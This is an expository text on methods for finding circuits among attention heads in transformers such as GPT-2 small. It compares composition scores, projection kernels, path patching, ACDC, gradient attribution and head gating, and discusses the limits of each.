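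Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, depend on key composition. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, and each word is one token. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so it adds a record of "Harry" to the vector at "Potter". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Harry" matches the key at "Potter", which contains that record. The head therefore attends to "Potter" and raises that word's logit.

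Value composition does not change either head's attention pattern, and the two heads act as one unit that moves information in two steps. If each head attends to the previous token, together they bring information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair is a possible virtual head.

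### The composition score

To measure these connections, Elhage and colleagues first combine each head's four matrices into two. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ turns the vector of an attended token into what the head adds to the stream. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ gives the attention score between the current token's vector $x_i$ and an earlier token's vector $x_j$, which is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. The composition score for key composition from head 1 to a later head 2 is

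$$\text{CS}_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

For query composition, the first matrix is the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and for value composition it is $W_{OV}^{(2)}$. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of both matrices prevents a head from scoring highly just because all its weights are large.

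The score lies between 0 and 1, but the practical range is narrower. If two matrices in GPT-2 small have unrelated directions, their score is typically 1/√768, or 0.036. If they use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, it is 1/√64, or 0.125. The score can exceed 0.125 only if some directions are much stronger than others in both matrices.

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. After subtracting the score expected for random matrices of the same shape, they found significant key composition from a single first-layer head to several second-layer heads, and no significant query or value composition. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads.

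The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a connection makes the later head attend to matching tokens or avoid them. Elhage and colleagues therefore examined the eigenvalues of the combined matrices, which were overwhelmingly positive, as expected of heads that match and copy tokens. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though such text lacks the usual patterns of language.

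After publication, the researchers found a bug in the calculation. Their software had moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The resulting number measured only how far the induction head's query drew on the directions into which the previous-token head had moved information. It responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected scores still show the connection from the previous-token head, but they also show that two of the induction heads depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, an influence the original account left out.

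Elhage and colleagues also tested whether the virtual heads mattered together even though none seemed important alone. This is the same problem as the 400 weak inputs, but in a real, very small model. They ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then ran it twice more with those patterns fixed. In the second run, they saved every head's output without adding it to the residual stream. In the third, they added the saved outputs in place of the new ones, so information could pass through at most one head before reaching the logits. The difference in loss between the third run and the intact model measures the joint contribution of all the virtual heads, and it was small. The test covers only value composition, because the attention patterns stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

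### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that the composition score depends too much on a few strong directions. They propose measuring only the overlap between the directions that two heads use.

A head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from another. To compare two subspaces, one finds the unit vector in each that makes the smallest possible angle with a unit vector in the other. One then does the same among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles, called principal angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

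$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The measure is 64 if the subspaces are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and 10 if they share exactly ten mutually perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular.

A stream with three dimensions shows how the two measures can disagree. Let the later head read with the matrix diag(10, 1, 0), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10, keeps the second and ignores the third. Let an earlier head write with diag(10, 0, 1). The product is diag(100, 0, 0), with a norm of 100, and each matrix has a norm of √101. The composition score is

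$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = 0.99$$

although the heads share only one of their two directions, so the kernel is 1. Now let the earlier head write with diag(1, 10, 0). The product is diag(10, 10, 0), with a norm of 14.1, and the composition score falls to 14.1/101, or 0.14. The heads now share both directions, and the kernel rises to 2, its maximum here.

Neither answer is wrong. Much more passes between the heads in the first case, if the input has a sizeable component along the first coordinate. In the second case, the later head can receive everything the earlier one writes, but it reads weakly from the directions in which the earlier head writes strongly. The kernel can also be badly wrong, because it ignores the size of the weights and so treats a direction that a head barely uses as equal to its main one. With a reader diag(10, 0.01, 0) and a writer diag(0.01, 10, 0), the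 kernel is still 2, although the composition score is 0.0014 and almost nothing gets through.

In return, the kernel is much less sensitive to how the weights are written. TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, simplifies a model's weights by default when it loads them, without changing the model's output. One of these changes moves the learned scale factors of the normalisation layers into the matrices that follow. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the 60 strongest connections in GPT-2 small before and after this simplification. The two lists shared 57 connections when ranked by the kernel, but only 18 when ranked by the composition score. Two researchers could therefore compute composition scores for the same model and get largely different lists if they loaded it differently.

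Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream also overlap. Each of the writer's 64 directions has on average one twelfth of its squared length inside the reader's subspace, so the expected kernel is

$$\frac{64^2}{768} \approx 5.3$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula for the spread that gives a standard deviation of only 0.11, so a kernel of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. But they warn against using this as a significance test. Real weights don't behave like random ones, even where a connection would make little sense, such as between an earlier head's value matrix and a later head's output matrix. The kernels for these pairs come closest to the random distribution, but their spread still differs noticeably from it. The kernels between outputs and later queries, keys or values differ much more.

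### Comparing the two rankings

Yamagiwa and colleagues first repeated the two-layer experiment on a similar model with eight heads per layer. The kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs, and it was also relatively high for many others.

They then compared the measures across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order, was 0.89 for query composition, 0.84 for key composition and 0.87 for value composition. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19, respectively.

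Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair enters the group by ranking high on at least one measure, so pairs that rank lower on the kernel must rank high on the composition score, and vice versa. This lowers the correlation even if the measures agree well overall. The drop still matters in practice, because researchers use the top of the list, and the top differs greatly between the measures.

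Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which ranking is more useful by checking how well each picked out 36 heads labeled with known roles. Most of the labels come from earlier work on the circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They went down each list of head pairs and calculated precision, the share of heads found so far that were labeled, and recall, the share of the 36 labeled heads found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be around 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the model's 144 heads are labeled.

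| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On average, the composition score did barely better than chance. The simplified score did 0.04 better. It compares only the matrix that writes and the matrix that reads, leaving out the sender's value matrix and the receiver's other matrices. The kernel, which also ignores the size of the weights, improved on the simplified score by another 0.09. For value composition, however, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures of how alike two matrices are, did much better than the kernel.

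This test favours measures that find the heads involved in one task. A high-ranking pair with no label counts as a mistake even if the heads work together on something nobody has studied, and Yamagiwa and colleagues accept that the composition score may capture such relationships. They also revised the labels. Twelve of the 36 heads were not in the original list, and most of these were added because they scored among the top ten previous-token or induction heads. The kernel does lead on this set of labels, but a score of 0.395 is still far from reliable detection.

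The kernel was better than the composition score at recognising some heads with the same role. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by the overlap of their key matrices. The kernel's area was 0.685 for picking out the 15 pairs formed by the six labelled induction heads, against 0.066 for the composition score, so induction heads read their keys from largely the same directions. An earlier head that writes in those directions can affect all of them at once, which makes a module containing only one of them arbitrary. The composition score was usually better for previous-token heads, and the kernel's area averaged only 0.047 over all roles and matrices.

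### How a ranking led to L4H7

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a diagram of the 20 largest kernels for each kind of composition. Some connections matched earlier findings, including key connections from previous-token heads to induction heads. L4H7 (head 7 of layer 4, counting both from zero), which had no label, also stood out. Its value matrix read directions that many earlier heads wrote in, and the key matrices of many later heads read directions that L4H7 wrote in.

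To check this impression, the researchers found, for each head, the later head whose value matrix overlapped most with its output, and added that overlap to the later head's total. L4H7 had the highest total, 228, followed by L11H3 with 181. They then did the same in the other direction, finding the earlier head whose output overlapped most with each later head's keys. L4H7 came first again with 264, ahead of the strongest previous-token head, which had 192. These totals don't correct for a head's layer, which determines how many possible partners it has.

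They then looked at where L4H7 attends. On sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, an average of 36% of its attention went from a token to itself. Yamagiwa and colleagues call it an identity head, a head that attends from each token to itself. The label is loose, since almost two thirds of L4H7's attention went elsewhere, and the same measure was between 64% and 97% for five heads in the first two layers. L4H7 stands out mainly because the other strong identity heads are all so early in the model.

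A head that attends to its own position moves no information between tokens, but it can read information from some directions of a token's vector and write it to others. L4H7 could therefore be a relay that collects what early heads have written and puts it where later heads' keys can read it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads that attend mainly to the present token may instead delete information to free up space in the residual stream. The overlaps are consistent with either function, and they could also arise without a relay if L4H7 simply used directions that many heads share. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not remove the head to see what would change, so the evidence for the hub is purely geometric, and they leave open whether the head is special.

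If L4H7 is a real hub, it is a problem for modular interpretation. A group of heads that seemed separate might still exchange information with the rest of the model through L4H7, and assigning L4H7 to one group would not remove its connections to the others. Ranking pairs was useful here because it identified L4H7, which had attracted little attention before, as a candidate for an experiment.

### Where to stop counting

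The diagram shows 20 connections per kind to keep it readable. With 10 per kind, it is sparse, but it still shows the links from previous-token heads to induction heads and links among the heads that copy names, and L4H7 still looks like a hub. With 30, it contains more information but is hard to read, and more unlabelled heads appear in the middle layers. The three versions show 30, 60 and 90 of the 28,512 connections, so even the largest omits 99.7% of them.

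Some of the missing connections are important. Earlier intervention experiments showed that duplicate-token heads (which detect that a name has occurred before) and induction heads both affect the keys of the inhibition heads, which keep the model from repeating that name. The kernels for these links are so small that the links don't appear even when the diagram includes 30 connections of each kind. The composition score misses other known links. For example, the query connections from the inhibition head L8H10 to the heads that copy names are prominent in the kernel's diagram but don't appear in any of the composition score's diagrams. A low rank by either measure is therefore poor evidence that two heads don't interact.

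The pairs below the cutoff may also matter in combination. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads in the layers before it. Suppose their outputs are independent, equal in length, and in directions unrelated to the ones the last-layer head reads. That head would still pick up one twelfth of the squared length of each output, for a total of 132/12, or 11 times the squared length of one output. A single perfectly aligned output could contribute at most its own squared length. The combined input would therefore typically be √11, or about 3.3, times as large as the strongest possible input from one head.

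Training may reduce this background. Elhage and colleagues wrote that most heads in their two-layer model composed much less than random matrices would, but this was before they found the bug, so it is unclear whether it holds. Much of the background could also be the same for every text or have no effect on attention. A ranking cannot settle this because it is based on each pair separately. For the two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues also subtracted the chance level and set negative results to zero, which is sensible in a search for strong links but removes the background.

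### Channels inside a head

Treating a head as a single unit can hide a strong connection that uses only one or two of its 64 directions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that the ordinary composition score was too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They therefore split each head's matrix into simpler ones with the singular value decomposition:

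$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each component reads the stream along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. Merullo and colleagues then calculated the composition score between one component of the earlier head and the whole later head.

Scoring components separately can reveal a connection that is hard to see in the score of the whole head. The squared score of a whole head is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by $s_k^2$. Suppose the 64 components are equally strong, one scores 0.2, and the other 63 score 0.036, the chance level. The whole head then scores only 0.044, which is close to chance even though one component scores more than five times the chance level.

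Merullo and colleagues examined four inhibition heads in the name-completion circuit and L9H9, a head that copies names. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for that head. The other inhibition heads each also had a single dominant component. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used two components to reach the value matrices of the inhibition heads. They call these narrow routes communication channels. Starting from a known channel, they looked for other heads that used it and report that they recovered almost the full circuit from the weights alone, although the starting point came from earlier experiments on the running model.

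A single component's strength $s_k$ cancels out of its composition score, so a component that contributes almost nothing can still score high. Its effect therefore has to be tested separately. Merullo and colleagues set one strength at a time to zero, rebuilt the head's weights, and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the right name than to the repeated one. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect for L7H3. These are large reductions for one direction in one head, but at least 86% of the difference remained after each removal, as expected if several heads carry the signal.

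Another experiment replaced the output of L8H10 with points along the line that its main channel writes along. Moving in one direction made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving in the other made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The channel therefore carries the position of the name to avoid, not the name itself. Other components and random heads did not have this effect.

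The channels also help explain a failure on a different task, in which the model must recall an item from a list. Merullo and colleagues found a three-dimensional subspace that GPT-2 uses to track the items' positions. As the list grows, the items crowd this subspace and the model increasingly copies the wrong one. Intervening on the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%. The researchers had first located the channel through another task, so its role here is good evidence that it isn't an artefact of that task's sentences.

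The method found nothing comparable for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, the connection that the composition score had identified in the two-layer model. One possible reason is that this connection has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which takes more than one or two dimensions. The kernel, which responds to broad overlap, does detect the connection in GPT-2 small. Each measure detects the kind of connection it was designed around, so a researcher who uses only one will miss other kinds.

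### Measuring a connection on a particular text

All the scores so far come from the weights alone. One can also apply the same decomposition to a running model. With $W_{QK}$ split into components, the attention score between two tokens becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

and one can see which of the 64 terms make the head attend to that token. This is the idea behind *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024). Franco and Crovella report that in GPT-2 small, a few terms often carry most of the signal. To find where the signal comes from, one takes the directions of those terms and checks which earlier heads wrote along them. This makes it possible, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, to identify circuits between heads from a single forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one text.

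A single pass also gives a score for each sender. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of the outputs of earlier parts, so the attention score is a sum with one term for every pair of senders, one on the query side and one on the key side. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each vector is a sum of 118 parts: the token's initial vector and the outputs of 108 heads and 9 MLP blocks. The attention score therefore has 118², or 13,924, terms. Apart from small constant terms, the sum is exact, so it includes even weak contributions.

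This gives a direct way to measure one kind of leak. Suppose a head's score for the right name is 3.0 higher than for the wrong one, and the proposed sender accounts for 1.2 of this, leaving 1.8 unexplained. The head turns scores into shares of attention with the softmax function, so a difference of $d$ between two scores makes one share $e^d$ times the other. The full difference makes the right name's share 20 times as large as the wrong one's, but the proposed sender alone would make it only 3.3 times as large. Because only differences between tokens matter, a sender that raised every token's score by 5.0 would have no effect on the shares, even though it would look very important in the sum.

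Such a score holds only for the text that produced it, however, and it doesn't predict what would happen without the sender.

### What the scores leave out

The scores based on weights all omit the normalisation layers. Before each block processes a token's vector, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scale factors and offsets. One can move the learned factors into the neighbouring weights, but the division depends on the whole vector. If the vector has a length of 10 and some part of the model adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, the total length becomes 14.1, so every other contribution is 29% smaller after normalisation. Any part can therefore weaken the input to any later part, even if they share no directions. In a single pass one knows the divisor and can hold it fixed, but removing a sender would change it.

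The measurement also leaves out MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A head can affect a later head by changing what an MLP block between them writes. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a model without MLPs. GPT-2 small has them, so two heads with no direct connection may still depend on each other through an MLP. A single pass includes the MLPs' outputs in its sum but does not trace them back to the heads that caused them.

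The composition score treats every input direction as equally likely, and the kernel gives every direction in a subspace equal weight, but real activations favour some directions over others. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to label each head with the words most closely aligned with the directions it writes in. The output of L10H6, for example, aligned with many words about politics. But when they averaged the heads' effects on next-token probabilities over a large collection of web text, they found no meaningful pattern, perhaps because most of the text was unrelated to each head's words.

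It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond GPT-2 small, which marks positions by adding a vector to each token. Many newer models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product of the query and key matrices then changes with the distance between two tokens, so a pair of heads has no single composition score for queries or keys. The rotation leaves the kernel's subspaces unchanged, but Yamagiwa and colleagues have not tested whether the kernel is still informative in these models.

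## Choosing heads to study by intervening on them

Composition scores and projection kernels rank heads without running the model, so they cannot show whether anything passes between two heads on a real text. Most circuit research therefore selects heads by causal effect. Researchers disturb a head or connection while the model processes a text, and keep it for study if the output changes enough. This measurement includes the effects of the normalisation layers and MLPs, which the weight-based scores leave out. But the result depends on the texts, what replaces the original activation, and the threshold below which a part counts as irrelevant.

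### The indirect-object task

The best-known case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that name two people, then repeat one name as that person gives something to the other. The next word should be the indirect object, the name that has appeared only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

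They also needed sentences that don't pose the task, so they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, leaving no repeated name and no right answer.

### Path patching

If an experimenter replaces a head's output and lets the rest of the model respond, the effect on the logits may have travelled through any later part. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route. To test the connection from head A to the query of a later head B, they proceed as follows:

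1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name version, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its saved output, except A, which gets its output from the three-name version. The MLPs recompute.
3. Record the query that B would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with that query inserted into B, and let everything after B respond normally.

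The score is the resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Because step 2 fixes all the other heads, the score excludes influence that reaches B through a third head but includes influence that passes through an MLP. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any number of paths.

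Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Replacing the direct contribution of L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 to the logits lowered the logit difference sharply, and replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. They then found four heads that affect the queries of the first three, and looked for heads that affect the values of those four. At each step they checked by other means what the new heads do. For example, they calculated what the first three heads would write if those heads attended fully to a name. In over 95% of cases that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

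| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the right name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route |
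| Previous-token heads | 2 | Supply the record that the induction heads match |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. It uses each of them only at certain tokens, so it covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. It also relies on all the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running and didn't try to explain.

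For most classes, they used no fixed cutoff and kept the heads whose effects stood out. For the backup heads, they used a cutoff of 2%, which they say was arbitrary.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing everything outside it, except the MLPs, with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so faithfulness was 87%.

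Their completeness test is stricter than the one Arora and colleagues use. It removes a set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the results should agree for any *K*. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so they tried three ways of choosing one. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

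Only the parts outside the circuit can cause this gap. They change the logit difference by 0.46 when the circuit is intact, but can change it by 3.09 when a few well-chosen heads are missing.

Minimality requires that each head matter in at least one setting. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads they could remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The weakest passed narrowly. Removing the backup head L9H0 from an already damaged circuit lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

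### Automating the search

Patching by hand is slow, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies a graph of the model's parts and connections (edges), a set of prompts, corrupted versions of the prompts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each part it tries to remove every incoming edge in turn by replacing what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph as pruned so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge, the edge goes for good if

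$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities lies from another and is zero if they are identical.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it could recover a circuit containing only heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

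ACDC tests each edge with the previously discarded edges still removed, so it can detect some joint effects that separate tests miss. In the earlier example, a part has one strong and 400 weak inputs and switches on when their total exceeds 5, and separate tests score every input at zero. Suppose removal means setting an input to zero. If ACDC tested the weak inputs first, it would discard 199 of them, reducing the total from 9.0 to 5.02, and keep the rest, because removing any more would switch the part off. If it tested the strong input first, it would discard that one, since the total would still be 8.0, and then keep 251 weak ones. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the results in one of their experiments.

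### Estimating the effects with gradients

Testing every edge separately is expensive, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them in the graph that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on the corrupted text and one run forwards and backwards on the original. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

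$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted texts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The first factor is how much the message would change, and the second is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in what $v$ receives. The researcher then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top *k*.

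Attribution patching gives only a rough estimate of the effects of patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with the true effects in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Yet across three tasks, the method matched hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC, which measures the effects directly. This result may have more to do with the hand-found circuits than with the method, since the paper notes that those circuits are imperfect.

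A gradient can also be zero where the effect is large. In the threshold example, suppose the part switches on gradually as its total passes 5. At a total of 9.0 it is fully on, so a small change in any input makes almost no difference and every edge scores near zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and original texts:

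$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the token vectors of the two texts, and Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. The total passes 5 somewhere between the two texts, and the gradient there is large.

They chose each circuit's *n* edges with a greedy search, trying values of *n* from 30 to 1,000, or 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges (325 to 650) that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as the original method's, although circuits based on the true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than both. Both gradient methods' circuits overlapped heavily with circuits found by hand, so one couldn't tell from the overlap which method's circuits were more faithful.

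Another way to set the cutoff is to choose a level of performance first. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in a model with a different architecture, sorts the edges by score and searches for the smallest set that reaches that level.

### Information flow routes and gates

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces a prediction using a single run on a single text, with no corrupted version. Wherever the model adds vectors together, the method scores each vector by how close it is to the sum, then traces the prediction backwards through the edges that score above a threshold. It therefore works on any text, including those for which nobody could write a matching corrupted version. But the method does not intervene on the model, so a high score does not prove that an edge affects the output.

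Causal head gating doesn't need paired texts either, but it intervenes on the heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They train all the gates together so that the model predicts the text of a task, leaving its weights fixed. Starting from these trained gates, they train twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1 to get $G^+$ and once with a slight pressure towards 0 to get $G^-$.

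If the task needs a head, the head's gate stays open even under pressure to close, so $G^-$ measures how much the head facilitates the task. If a head is harmful, its gate stays closed even under pressure to open, so $1 - G^+$ measures interference. If a head is irrelevant, its gate follows the pressure in both directions, and $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ measures this. For instance, a head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.8$ scores 0.8 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.18 for irrelevance. Nam and colleagues assign a head one of these roles if its score for that role is at least 0.5. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 26% of heads facilitated a syntax task and 53% facilitated mathematics.

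### What falls below the threshold

A threshold can discard most of an effect even when the scores are accurate. In the same example, each weak input supplies only 0.2% of the total, so a 1% cutoff would keep the strong input and discard all the weak ones, which together supply 89%.

A faithfulness test should catch this, because it removes everything outside the circuit at once. On the indirect-object sentences, the discarded parts together accounted for 13% of the logit difference, which is good evidence that no large surplus of weak contributions was missing there. However, the 13% is a net figure, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel. In an experiment with an early version of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues saw the logit difference rise as high as 5.0 and fall as low as 1.5 during a single run, compared with a reference value of 3.55. Evidently, removing some edges raised the logit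 difference and removing others lowered it, so a circuit can score close to 100% because two large errors cancel.

The clearest joint effect in GPT-2 small comes from the MLPs. Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that only the first had a large effect. But when they removed the other 11 together, the logit difference fell from about 3.56 to −1.1, which means the wrong name had the higher logit. The MLPs may perform the same function, or each may contribute a little that the rest of the model needs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and removing so much at once may also push the model into states it never normally reaches.

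Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review of head removal, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat redundant heads as a problem for the idea of a head's importance. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one, so neither has an importance of its own. Eight of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit are included because they can do the job of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues found these eight only because removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

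### Other ablations and other circuits

Which heads count as part of the circuit also depends on what replaces the removed activations. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three different names, because every sentence in the task repeats a name. Averages over the task sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, so the heads that detect repetition would look less necessary than they are.

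Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges of circuits found by hand from other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.87 when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs and 0.54 when it replaced them with zeros. In two tiny transformers whose weights implement a known algorithm, corrupted activations did poorly and zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, so neither replacement is always better. Faithfulness scores are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation procedure partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

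Even with the procedure fixed, several circuits can pass. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the others. It matched the full model about as well as their original circuit did. The simpler circuit was easier to expose as incomplete by random removals, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

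In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on Boolean functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, where listing every candidate is impossible, but it shows that passing a faithfulness test is not enough to single out one explanation.

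Nam and colleagues applied head gating to larger models and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On the syntax task, between 68% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, counted as facilitating in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may come from the fitting itself, since a head needs to pass the cutoff only once to be counted in the first figure but all ten times to be counted in the second. It is harder to explain in this way why more heads were consistent on mathematics than on syntax.

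If the circuit isn't unique, it makes more sense to compare methods than to ask which one found the true circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores each method's circuits over a range of sizes so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. There, attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the edges were the best at locating circuits. This helps researchers choose a method, but a high score means only that the selected edges reproduce the behaviour on the benchmark's tasks.

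### The same heads on other text

All these methods except information flow routes select heads for one task at a time, and researchers usually name the heads based on that task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, using a tool for viewing a head's attention over a broad range of text. Earlier work had described one head as measuring the width of the current line. On broad data, it also links the two tokens of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Even this description was incomplete, because when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that none of the individual examples had suggested.

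A second head had been identified by its role in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think that the head copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and that choosing an answer is one instance of this, but they aren't fully convinced.

For a third head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The rule was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory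 Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. An account based only on the words would have missed the earlier head's influence, which would therefore have been a leak.

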